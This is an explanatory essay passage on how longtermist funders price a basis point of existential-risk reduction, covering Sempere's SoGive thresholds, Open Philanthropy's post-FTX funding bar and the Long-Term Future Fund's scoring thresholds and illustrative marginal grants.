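Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had written that he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as effective altruism's global health fund. One participant used this estimate to calculate a dollar figure per basis point, but warned that the method was wrong because it started from the conclusion.

They assumed that the global health fund did as well as GiveWell's top charities, which could achieve the equivalent of saving a young child's life for $4,250. On Todd's estimate, the same $4,250 given to the Long-Term Future Fund would save 10 to 100 people from dying in an extinction event. One basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 deaths in a world of 8 billion, so its price is

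800,000 × $4,250 / 100 = $34 million, up to 800,000 × $4,250 / 10 = $340 million

The calculation divides $3.4 billion, almost exactly the break-even price for people alive today, by Todd's multiple, which contains all the information about AI safety. Dividing $3.4 billion by the other prices gives their multiples. Zhang's $100 million implies that longtermist grants are 34 times as good as GiveWell's charities for present people alone, and Habryka's $1 billion implies that they are 3.4 times as good.

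The participant also assumed that the fund's grants do good only by preventing extinction in the next 100 years, and that future generations don't count. Both assumptions make the price too low if Todd was thinking more broadly. If nine tenths of the value he saw in the Long-Term Future Fund came from future generations, for example, the fund would save only 1 to 10 present people for each $4,250, and a basis point would cost $340 million to $3.4 billion. Todd was also estimating how good the fund's grants were, so even a correct conversion would give the price the fund was paying for a basis point, not the most that a funder should pay.

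### Sempere's thresholds for SoGive

SoGive commissioned Sempere's review a few years before he published it. He wanted to set two thresholds, a price so low that a funder should certainly pay it and one so high that a funder should certainly refuse. He added a benchmark between them, based on technical AI safety research. For each threshold, he wrote down a plausible range for every input and used a computer to combine the ranges.

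#### All the money divided by all the risk

Sempere's lower threshold is $5.4 million per basis point. He reasoned that it would be a good outcome if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. He estimated that money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. He thinks a funder should be eager to buy risk reduction at the lower threshold.

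A firmer argument supports the same threshold. A community that spends B dollars against R basis points of risk can avert at most R basis points, so it must pay at least B/R per basis point on average. The last basis point it averts will cost at least as much as the average. A project that averts risk for less than B/R per basis point therefore clears the bar of any community that intends to spend all its money.

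A funder may still have reason to accept projects above $5.4 million per basis point. If money can remove only a tenth of the risk, the average price is at least ten times higher, and a funder that insisted on $5.4 million might never spend anything. A commenter on an earlier SoGive post, though, thought that work to slow down AI could easily avert a basis point for $1 million.

The threshold rises in proportion to the money available. Sempere got his lower limit of $3 billion by assuming that Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion and would spend only some of it on existential risk. Dividing the $50 billion that participants assumed in 2021 by his range for the risk gives $17 million to $71 million per basis point.

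#### Technical AI safety research

GiveWell compares charities with GiveDirectly, and Sempere wanted a similar benchmark for existential risk. He considered the Long-Term Future Fund but decided its returns diminished too steeply for a stable benchmark. He instead chose technical AI safety research by talented students in programs such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. If a project does worse than this, a donor might as well fund more of these researchers.

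His calculation treats the AI safety community as one large project:

cost per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked so far) / basis points averted

He assumed 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, with careers of three to seven years. He also assumed that together they had averted 1 to 200 basis points of risk (0.01% to 2%). This gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million.

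The risk averted is the least certain input. Sempere thought the effect wasn't completely negligible but was definitely below 5%, and took 2% as a reasonable upper limit. A participant in the 2021 debate said they would be at least twice as worried about AI if the existential risk research community and all its past work disappeared. If AI risk is 10% with the community, doubling it would add 1,000 basis points, five times Sempere's maximum. SoGive's editor also suspected that the effect could be larger, the community smaller and the careers much shorter, all of which would lower the price, but that each person might cost more, which would raise it.

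The formula averages the value of everyone who has worked in the field, but a donor wants to know the value of adding one more researcher. If a few exceptional people do most of the good, as Sempere suspects, a typical newcomer does far less good than the average. He answers that MATS selects well enough to include some of these exceptional people, so it probably does at least as well as the community as a whole.

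He was also unsure that the community had done more good than harm. People close to it helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. His calculation counts only the benefits, because he considers technical research relatively harmless. That may be fair for an individual project on, say, understanding the inside of neural networks, but it means the $27 million figure doesn't account for any harm.

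#### The largest check humanity could cash

Sempere based the upper threshold on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. The project would cost between $1 trillion and $1,000 trillion. The geometric mean of those two figures is about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed. Sempere would definitely not fund anything that costs more per basis point.

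He concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend isn't strictly a limit on what a small donor should pay, since a small group might care more about the distant future or coordinate better. He still treats a cost above the threshold as a warning sign, because such a project couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world paid for more projects like it.

The starting risk of 100% is a bigger weakness, because a smaller risk would leave fewer basis points to divide the cost by. If the same workforce eliminated the 17% risk that Shulman and Thornley take from Ord, each basis point would cost almost $19 billion, close to Cotra's figure for pathogen research. The $3 billion is also an average over the whole project, and the last few basis points would surely cost more than the first. A price of $5 billion per basis point is a good reason to suspect that a project is wasteful, but it isn't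 proof.

#### Three averages from one model

Sempere's headline figure of $5.4 million is a mean, while his $27 million and $3 billion figures are medians. His results also include the mean number of basis points averted per million dollars, which the last column below converts to a cost per basis point.

| Threshold | Median cost | Mean cost | Cost from mean basis points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
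| All money / all risk | $4.2M | $5.4M | $3.5M |
| Technical AI safety research | $27M | $94B | $7.4M |
| Largest possible project | $3.2B | $6.6B | $1.5B |

The choice hardly matters in the first row, but in the second it changes the price by a factor of more than 10,000. Suppose a $100 million program has an even chance of averting either 100 basis points or 0.01. It would cost either $1 million or $10 billion per basis point, for a mean of about $5 billion. But the program averts about 50 basis points on average, or one for every $2 million. The case where the program achieves almost nothing accounts for nearly all of the mean cost, even though a funder can lose at most $100 million in that case.

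A funder who wants to avert as much risk as possible in expectation should use the last column. In that column, Sempere's inputs put technical AI safety research at $7.4 million per basis point instead of $27 million, which makes the benchmark more than three times as strict. The lower figure also depends more on the optimistic end of his range, where the community has already averted a percentage point or two of risk.

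### The prices applied to five grants

The five $10 million applications in the worked example cost $10 million, $20 million, $50 million, $100 million and $200 million per basis point. A funder that used one of the published prices as its bar, and had enough money, would approve the following applications.

| Bar per basis point | Whose figure | Grants approved |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4M | Sempere, all money / all risk | None |
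| $25M | Participant who reversed the trade | A, B |
| $27M | Sempere, technical research (median) | A, B |
| $34M–$340M | Calculation from Todd's multiple | A and B, up to all five |
| $100M | Zhang | A, B, C, D |
| $154M | Participant who imagined losing funds | A, B, C, D |
| $1B | Habryka | All five |
| $3B | Sempere, largest possible project | All five |
| $20B | Cotra, pathogen research | All five |

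Everyone who named $1 billion or more would make the same decisions on these applications, so the difference between Habryka's and Cotra's figures doesn't matter here. Whether C and D are funded depends on whether the figure used is $25 million or $100 million.

In the example, though, the funder knows what each project will achieve. Sempere's range for technical safety research, which many AI safety grants fund, runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a factor of about 700. A grant with that range could clear the strictest bar in the table or fail to meet Habryka's.

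## How Open Philanthropy reset its bar after FTX collapsed

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had to tell its grantmakers within weeks which longtermist projects they could still fund. It couldn't wait for better estimates of what a basis point of risk reduction costs, so it set the new bar using a ranking and a yearly budget.

### The money people expected

80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, including $22.5 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX. The community was spending only about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total. At a 2020 meeting of its leaders, the median view was that it should spend 3% a year, which would be about $1.4 billion of the $46 billion.

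By the following spring, Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had reached $24 billion. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) calculated that the movement would have to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend its investment returns. MacAskill, who was on the Future Fund's team, guessed that the fund would grant $300 million in 2022, $1.2 billion less than a year's return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang.

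He concluded that projects that could absorb a lot of money now mattered more relative to those with the highest possible impact per dollar, even if they were less cost-effective. In the worked example, this would mean looking further down the list. He still thought the bar for the last dollar was very high, because cash transfers, pandemic technology or computing power for careful AI labs could easily use up all the movement's money.

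80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and MacAskill warned that total funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed. But MacAskill thought people should prepare above all for a large increase in funding, because they could achieve more in that case.

### What the Future Fund said about its standards

The Future Fund never published a bar. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, described its checks in response to worries about careless spending. According to Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, a typical grant needed a recommendation from a staff member or regrantor, a screening for red flags, an endorsement from another staff member and an independent final sign-off. Technical experts also reviewed some grants. (A regrantor was an outsider with a budget to give away on the fund's behalf.)

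These checks were mainly meant to catch harmful or foolish grants. Beckstead said staff made rough cost-effectiveness estimates when they disagreed about a large grant or a whole area, which covered a minority of decisions. He kept some numbers in mind for the size of each existential risk, close to Toby Ord's, but the fund had no standardized estimates. He put more weight on whether a project addressed a key problem, how concrete its plans were and how fast its budget could reasonably grow.

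By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). More than 100 regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and the fund approved their grants by default unless it found a problem. It thought it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of those grants, by dollar value, on its own judgment.

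The fund also held an open call and financed 69 of the more than 1,700 applications, or 4%. MacAskill cited the rejection rate as a sign that money was still hard to get. Linch Zhang was unconvinced, because a rejection rate depends so much on who applies. He pointed out that Walmart had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in Washington, DC, in 2014, a higher rate than the Future Fund's, though Walmart was not more selective. According to the fund's own update, most of the applications had little to do with its goals and staff could reject them quickly, which supports Zhang's argument.

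Beckstead and colleagues were working on a standardized way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants. FTX failed a little over four months later.

### Why Open Philanthropy paused

At the time, Open Philanthropy had not defined its bar exactly. Its grantmakers relied on general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. That guidance was based on the assumption that FTX money would be available.

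In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and longtermist community building. It still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, if they seemed highly likely to clear whatever bar it eventually set. It announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, about a month after lifting it.

The loss of FTX money was the most sudden reason Open Philanthropy reset its bar. When the FTX Future Fund launched, Beckstead had described its work as highly continuous with Open Philanthropy's, so many of the projects that lost FTX funding were ones Open Philanthropy would want to consider, and it opened a program for them.

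Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive with Karnofsky. Much of the loss came from Meta's shares, though Karnofsky cautioned that these made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed. Outsiders couldn't easily tell how much was left. In a reply reproduced in Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022), Moskovitz wrote that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was close but missed about $3 billion in foundations, while Forbes's was roughly half of Bloomberg's.

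The third cause, unrelated to the crash, was that the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending were both growing. Berger recalled that longtermist spending had mostly depended on how many good grants the staff could find. By 2022 the field could use more money productively, but the available funding was shrinking.

Berger later estimated how much the loss of FTX mattered. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, a prediction that Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, the funding it expected for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes by default that returns are logarithmic. If F is total funding, the total good done is then

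k × ln(F)

for some constant k, and the next dollar does k/F of good. Halving F doubles k/F, so Berger expected the marginal grant to become more than twice as cost-effective.

Berger's factor covers only the loss of FTX. If Open Philanthropy's own longtermist money also halved, the field would have less than a quarter of the funding it had expected, and the marginal grant would be more than four times as cost-effective. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had recovered half its losses, which would lower the factor to at least about 2.7. It could lower the factor further by moving money from global health to catastrophic risks. All these factors depend on the logarithmic curve, which Open Philanthropy uses because it has no better data.

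Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health grants, so that each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That is equivalent to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50 spent. It had no comparable unit for expressing a change in its bar for longtermist grants.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

Karnofsky asked the head of each longtermist team to rank their team's grants. He merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but adding some judgments of his own. The merged list covered nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-associated funders had made. The rankings drew on rough estimates of impact and on the grantmakers' intuitions.

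The instruction was to rank grants so that, of any two, the higher was the one Open Philanthropy would choose if it could make only one. This ranking can differ from a ranking by impact per dollar. Suppose a $10 million grant averts half a basis point of risk and a $100,000 grant averts a hundredth of one. A funder who could make only one would choose the large grant, because it averts 50 times as much risk. But the large grant costs $20 million per basis point and the small one $10 million, so a funder with a limited budget should put the small grant first and then make both if the money allows.

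Karnofsky at first defended the forced choice because he expected any money saved by making the smaller grant to do much less good elsewhere. After discussing it with Bastian Stern, he decided impact per dollar was the better standard. He suspected most of the rankers had used that standard anyway, since the instructions were vague.

Some grants appeared on the list more than once. To account for diminishing returns, staff sometimes split a grant into portions and ranked the first $1 million separately from the next.

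The finished list told Open Philanthropy which grants it would have made with any given budget. It still had to choose the budget.

### From capital to a yearly budget

Karnofsky estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. Suppose that capital K earns a real return r, and that the funder withdraws the same amount W at the end of each year for T years. For the money to run out exactly at the end, the present value of all the withdrawals must equal K:

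W/(1 + r) + W/(1 + r)² + … + W/(1 + r)^T = K

Adding up the series and dividing by K gives the share of the initial capital that the funder can spend each year:

s = W/K = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

At a 5% return, a funder can spend 8.0% of its original capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. If it spends 5% or less, it never runs out. Lasting thirty more years lowers annual spending by only 2.5 percentage points because most of the spending over 50 years comes from returns.

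Karnofsky also had to guess how much of Open Philanthropy's money was available for longtermist work. Such work had received about 30% of its funding through 2022, and he assumed a future share of 30% to 50%. He considered this conservative, because a review then under way might raise the share above 50%. For every $10 billion of total assets, his assumptions give these yearly budgets:

| Longtermist share | Spent over 50 years | Spent over 20 years |
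|---|---|---|
| 30% | $164M | $241M |
| 50% | $274M | $401M |

He wrote that the difference between 20 and 50 years wasn't huge, but it raises the budget by 46%. Increasing the share from 30% to 50% raises it by 67%. Before any grant is evaluated, these two choices together change the budget by a factor of almost 2.5.

Under the policy he chose, spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which means it started at about 4% of capital. At a 5% return, the endowment would have kept growing.

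Karnofsky wanted a strict bar right away because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available capital for the next few years. If they did, the bar would have to rise again later, so it made sense to save money for the better grants to come. Beyond that, he wanted to be on pace to spend the money within about 20 years and hoped other funders would have arrived by then.

#### Too slow for short timelines?

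In a comment on the announcement, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea said he thought even 20 years was very conservative, since many people now expected human-level AI much sooner. He suggested planning for scenarios in which Open Philanthropy spent its money, or at least the part for AI, in 5 to 10 years. Robi Rahman agreed that a slow stream of grants over 50 years made no sense if human-level AI would arrive in 20.

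By the formula, at a 5% return, spending everything in 10 years takes 13% of the initial capital each year, and spending it in five takes 23%. Open Philanthropy would have had to spend three to six times as much as it planned, on a list whose lower tiers it had just decided not to fund.

In March 2023, Karnofsky replied that a median forecast of transformative AI in well under 20 years wouldn't by itself justify spending everything sooner. He said Open Philanthropy might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do. He also thought even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason to hold money back. He accepted that faster spending would be right if the grants below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranked list, he didn't think they were.

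This is a sound reply to the claim that short timelines alone settle the question, but it relies on his impression of the grants below the bar, which nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check.

### Where the line fell

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They calculated the cost of funding tiers 1 and 2, then tiers 1 to 3, and so on, and compared each total with the yearly budget. They agreed, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better.

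Open Philanthropy would also fund tier-5 grants if they didn't take long to investigate and didn't imply a promise of support for many years, because it might stop funding that tier if better applications kept coming.

Grantmakers were to fund a new application if it seemed at least as good value for money as the weakest grants in tier 4. They had to know some of those grants well to apply this rule, which is also why Karnofsky couldn't tell the public much about where the bar was.

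What he could give were percentages of the longtermist money that Open Philanthropy had granted in the 18 months:

- About 40% would have qualified for tier 4 or better.
- About 70% would have qualified for tier 5 or better.
- About 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have cleared the new bar.

Haydn Belfield tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database. He counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. By his count, $94 million of this would have cleared the new bar at tier 4, and $165 million if the bar included all of tier 5. The ten largest grants made up more than half the total, and the $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone made up 17%. Moving that grant across the bar would have changed the share of money clearing it by 17 percentage points, unless staff had split the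 grant into tranches.

Belfield asked whether a new project now had to beat the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. That is nearly right, but the percentages describe a median rather than an average. In the worked example, grant C is the median and averts 0.2 basis points. The five grants avert 0.37 basis points on average because A averts so much, so C would clear a bar set at the median but not one set at the average.

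### By what factor the bar rose

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because longtermist grants were so hard to quantify that his team had ranked them instead.

You can't calculate the factor from a ranking, even a perfect one. If the funder in the worked example used to approve all five grants and now approves only the best three, the bar moves from $200 million per basis point to $50 million and becomes four times as strict. If the grants had instead cost $10 million, $11 million, $12 million, $13 million and $14 million per basis point, the ranking and the share approved would be the same, but the bar would move only from $14 million to $12 million, and the marginal grant would be 17% better.

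Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks varied more in cost-effectiveness than its work on global health, with some opportunities very far above the bar and others, which it didn't fund, very far below. With that much variation, cutting nearly half the spending probably meant raising the bar a lot.

His logarithmic curve gives a rough estimate of how far the bar rose. If the next dollar does k/F of good, where F is total spending, then keeping only 55% of the old spending makes the marginal grant 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as cost-effective. Using 70% and 40% gives factors of 1.4 and 2.5. The 1.8 figure is close to Berger's estimate of more than two for the loss of FTX, but their agreement is weak evidence because both come from the same assumed curve. Open Philanthropy has stated only the percentages.

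### Why spending could hold steady

Karnofsky could still expect Open Philanthropy's spending to hold steady or rise even though it would reject 45% of its old grants, as some rough arithmetic shows.

Belfield's figure of $235 million over 18 months is about $157 million a year. If 55% of that still cleared the new bar, Open Philanthropy would need another $70 million a year of good grants to keep its spending steady. Sempere reported that the FTX Foundation had given away $160 million by September 2022, and he guessed that 50% to 80% of it, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes. If that was a year's giving and 55% of it would also clear the new bar, FTX's former grantees alone could use $44 million to $70 million a year. Some of them worked outside Open Philanthropy's areas, but the community's growth also brought in new applicants.

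Karnofsky's forecast held up in the first year. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking on catastrophic risks hadn't "increased much yet", and that the expansion in 2023 consisted more of hiring staff than of giving money.

### Setting a bar by value or by budget

Karnofsky used a budget-based bar, which follows from a sustainable rate of spending, but he didn't think this was the ideal way to set one. In theory, Open Philanthropy should estimate the value per dollar of its present and future grants and make any grant that would do more good per dollar than the last dollar it spends. Cotra's project had tried to find this value-based bar.

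His reason was practical. He had tried value-based methods himself and seen others try them, but they never produced a recommendation he understood and believed enough to override his informal judgment. Doing better would take far more time than anyone had yet put in, and he wanted staff to use that time to find and assess grants.

Ranking grants has an advantage here because some of the worst uncertainties cancel out. If the risk from AI is 1% instead of 10%, every AI safety grant might avert a tenth as much risk, but the order of the grants would stay the same.

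The advantage of ranking grants within each team disappears when someone merges the lists. If the risk from AI were ten times lower, AI grants would rank lower relative to biosecurity grants, but neither team's ranking can show how much lower. Karnofsky had to compare grants across the two teams himself.

A funder also can't tell from its budget whether the last grant on the list is worth making. If every project in the worked example cost 1,000 times as much per basis point, the ranking would be identical, and a funder with $30 million would still approve A, B and C. But C would now cost $50 billion per basis point, more than ten times the break-even price for people alive today, so a donor who counted only those people should give the money to malaria charities. If every project instead cost a thousandth as much per basis point, the funder should want to spend its endowment as fast as possible,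 but if it followed the budget it would still stop at C.

Open Philanthropy made those judgments of value when it chose the numbers behind the budget. It has to compare longtermist grants with global health grants to justify a longtermist share of 30% or 50%, and present grants with future ones to justify a horizon of 20 or 50 years. According to Berger, a review of the share that began in late 2022 concluded that the case for putting marginal money into catastrophic risks had become stronger, provided that staff could find cost-effective grants. Value therefore entered the decision informally, through the share, the horizon and the staff's sense of whether tier-5 grants were any good.

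Karnofsky's choice still seems reasonable for an organization that had to replace its guidance in about a month. Sempere's estimate for technical safety research spans a factor of 700, and a bar based on such estimates would have been little use to grantmakers. The budget at least kept Open Philanthropy from committing money faster than it could sustain. But it is a much weaker reason to think that grants just below the line weren't worth funding.

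### The dispute over publishing the tiers

Open Philanthropy told applicants which tier its bar ran through, but not which grants were in that tier. A forum user, weeatquince, who worked on starting new charities, asked it to publish the whole list. Founders in global health could find out what standard they had to beat, because GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were specific about who fell above and below it. But founders in biosecurity could see only which grants Open Philanthropy had made, not why, and the uncertainty made some hesitate to start.

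Other funders could also use the list to find gaps. For example, weeatquince had criticized the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work, and some other funders had then looked into the area. weeatquince could make that criticism only because the fund published its grants and evaluations.

Another user, Aleks_K, replied that people would read a tier as a grade for the organization, though staff had ranked a particular grant and one organization could have activities in several tiers. Aleks_K also expected readers to try to infer the bar from public descriptions that left out much of what the grantmakers knew, and organizations to ask for explanations, which would take up everyone's time. weeatquince answered that GiveWell published evaluations without insurmountable trouble, and that Open Philanthropy could remove names and exact amounts.

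A commenter called Jason doubted that the tiers were accurate enough to publish. Staff had compiled them quickly to find the funding bar, so they had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2. He suggested treating each tier as uncertain by one in either direction. A grant placed in tier 4, where funding was certain, might therefore belong in tier 5, where funding was conditional.

Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees choose whether to reveal their tiers, and volunteered the Atlas Fellowship even if its tier wasn't very good. Peter Wildeford did the same for Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka for Lightcone. Belfield thought asking everyone would be slow, since Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to see their tier and perhaps contest it before deciding. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide over 90% of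 the value. Zhang joked that he would opt in any organization he founded, but only if its tier was pretty good. If enough grantees thought that way, the published examples would make the bar look higher than it was.

A few days later, Vollmer withdrew his proposal. He still wanted to know the Atlas Fellowship's tier and didn't mind others knowing it, but he no longer trusted the forum's readers to interpret the tiers correctly.

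Several commenters on both sides thought Open Philanthropy should at least tell grantees privately which tier they were in. As far as Wildeford knew, it hadn't. Telling them privately would have avoided most of the objections to a public list, and the information would have been useful to organizations in tier 5, because Open Philanthropy had already said it might stop funding that tier.

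## How the Long-Term Future Fund describes its marginal grant

Unlike Open Philanthropy, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) showed outsiders what grants near their bar looked like. In August 2023, they gave donors a number and a list of fictional examples based on real applications.

### How the managers scored applications

Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh described the system.

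In principle, a score of zero means making the grant is no better than burning the money, and a negative score means the project would do harm even if it were free. Managers applied this differently. One wrote in the comments that they usually gave a low positive score to projects they weakly suspected of being harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such projects a negative score but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

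These habits can determine whether a project gets a grant. Suppose two managers each give a project 4 and a third has mild doubts. The project passes with an average of 3.0 if the third manager gives it +1, but fails with an average of 2.3 if the third score is −1.

The fund often had few assessments to average. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as chair, Asya Bergal (2023) said that by default only one manager looked at most applications, and she gave a second opinion. The fund had grown too large for its part-time staff. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, an acceptance rate of 16%. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million in total, and the acceptance rate was 30%.

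Bergal had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. A funder who sees all the applications at once can rank them and stop when the money runs out, as in the worked example. With rolling applications, the managers have to decide on this month's requests before they see next month's, so they need to set a threshold in advance.

### From 2.0 to 2.9

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5 until July 2023. By August it was 2.9.

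Bergal set the first increase, to 2.5, by looking at funding gaps and the remaining money across the longtermist field, according to Zhang and Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. The second increase, to 2.9, came from fear that the fund itself would run short of cash. The 2.5 threshold was therefore closer to a value-based bar, while 2.9 was a budget-based one. The managers thought projects scoring between 2.5 and 2.9 deserved funding by the field's standards, but they couldn't pay for them.

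Donations had fallen to about $100,000 a month. Zhang and Parikh attributed much of this to the FTX crash, which had also left other longtermist organizations short of money, and some of it to a bad year for tech stocks and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, also stopped giving it a guaranteed amount, because both organizations wanted the fund to be more independent. Bergal, who worked for both, stepped down as chair for the same reason.

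Meanwhile, more people were applying, and their applications were better on average. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, mentioned the many participants in the SERI MATS research program who wanted to continue their projects. He considered their applications urgent and unusually strong.

The cost of maintaining each threshold shows how the pool of applications had grown. The fund would have needed about $7.5 million for six months to keep the threshold at 2.0. It had never spent that much in six months when 2.0 was its actual threshold, because too few applications met it. Even a threshold of 2.5 would have cost $5 million, slightly more than half of the $9.1 million the fund had granted in the year to March. Like Open Philanthropy, the LTFF could turn down projects it used to accept and still spend as much as before.

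### Raising money to restore the old threshold

Karnofsky had worked out the bar from a budget, whereas Zhang and Parikh started with a bar of 2.5 and asked donors for enough money to return to it. By the end of August they estimated that this would cost $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months, plus $200,000 for running costs.

Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. Zhang and Parikh expected about $700,000 in donations without a special appeal, which the match would turn into $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million. The match would run out once donors had given $1.75 million, so closing the gap would take another $2 million from donors and $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy.

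The match complicated the donor's decision. Let L be the good that the next dollar does at the LTFF, and P the good that a dollar does in Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, where the matching money would probably have gone. A $1 donation also moves $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants to the LTFF, so it achieves

L + 2(L − P) = 3L − 2P

Zhang and Parikh advised donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something between one and three times as good as the LTFF's marginal grants, depending on how the donor valued Open Philanthropy's money. The multiple is three if that money would otherwise have done nothing, and one if it would have done as much good as the LTFF's.

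The value can also fall below L. If Open Philanthropy's marginal grant were 1.5 times as good as the LTFF's, a matched donation would achieve nothing. Parikh took Open Philanthropy's past support and its offer to match donations as evidence that it rated the LTFF above its alternatives. A commenter was less sure, because Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar and might have decided that the LTFF no longer met it.

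By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match tripled to $3.3 million. This was enough for $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. Donors used up the rest of the match by 21 December.

### What each budget would buy

To show donors what their money would fund, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring, as in the worked example's table. He then grouped the applications by how much money the fund would need to reach them. He and Zhang picked some at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them so that nobody could recognize the applicants.

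| Six-month budget | Threshold | Examples of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a vital contractor at a leading AI safety organization ($40,000) |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of studying the inner workings of models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
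| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series on why this century matters ($15,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to try a new research area after an earlier grant produced little ($85,000); communications training for staff of longtermist organizations ($58,000) |
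| $10M | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in philosophy for a student who wrote a thesis on existential risk ($12,000); travel to present a paper that the managers don't consider very important ($2,000) |

Each row shows what the fund would pay for after funding the rows above it. With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would pay for everything in the first two rows and $200,000 worth of the third.

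As the budget grows, the fund takes more risks on people as well as ideas. With a budget of $100,000, it supports people who come highly recommended or already work with a respected team. With $7.5 million, it gives a second grant to someone whose first went badly. The table shows why Sempere thought the fund's returns diminished too steeply for it to serve as a benchmark.

The extremes of the table are less realistic than the middle. If the fund had only $100,000, many of its managers would quit, and the rest would probably spend their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the managers might commission better projects instead of accepting weaker applications. The managers also assumed that extra money wouldn't attract better applicants, so quality may decline more slowly than the table shows.

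One commenter pointed out that the random selection gave small grants the same chance of being picked as large ones. The fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. One of the three grants in the $100,000 group was $4,000 in travel costs for a biosecurity expert, which was only 4% of the group's money. The larger examples are therefore a better guide to where a typical dollar goes.

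The managers also disagreed about that biosecurity grant. Some of them wouldn't have funded any biosecurity work on such a small budget. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that the final ranking probably doesn't match any one manager's views very well.

### The borderline applicant

Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant. A student who is about to finish a degree at an Ivy League or similar university, or who recently graduated, asks for money to do independent research in an important field. The managers don't find the proposal especially compelling. The applicant's mentor, perhaps a fairly well-known AI safety researcher, may be excited about the project even though the managers and their advisers aren't. Other applicants of this type want to take a course on AI safety, or to read and think so they can decide which catastrophic risks to focus their career on.

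Such applicants usually show some interest, perhaps through a local effective altruism group, and are more capable than average but not exceptional. Zhang would think better of them if they had a stronger record or showed more dedication or unusual talent. Signs of dishonesty or reckless unilateral action would count against them, as would rumors of shady behavior that weren't serious enough for a formal investigation.

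He thought the median application of this kind would fall just above the threshold of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund would probably have approved this person's application in October 2022 and rejected it in December, even though neither the person nor the project had changed.

### Why 2.9 is not 16% stricter than 2.5

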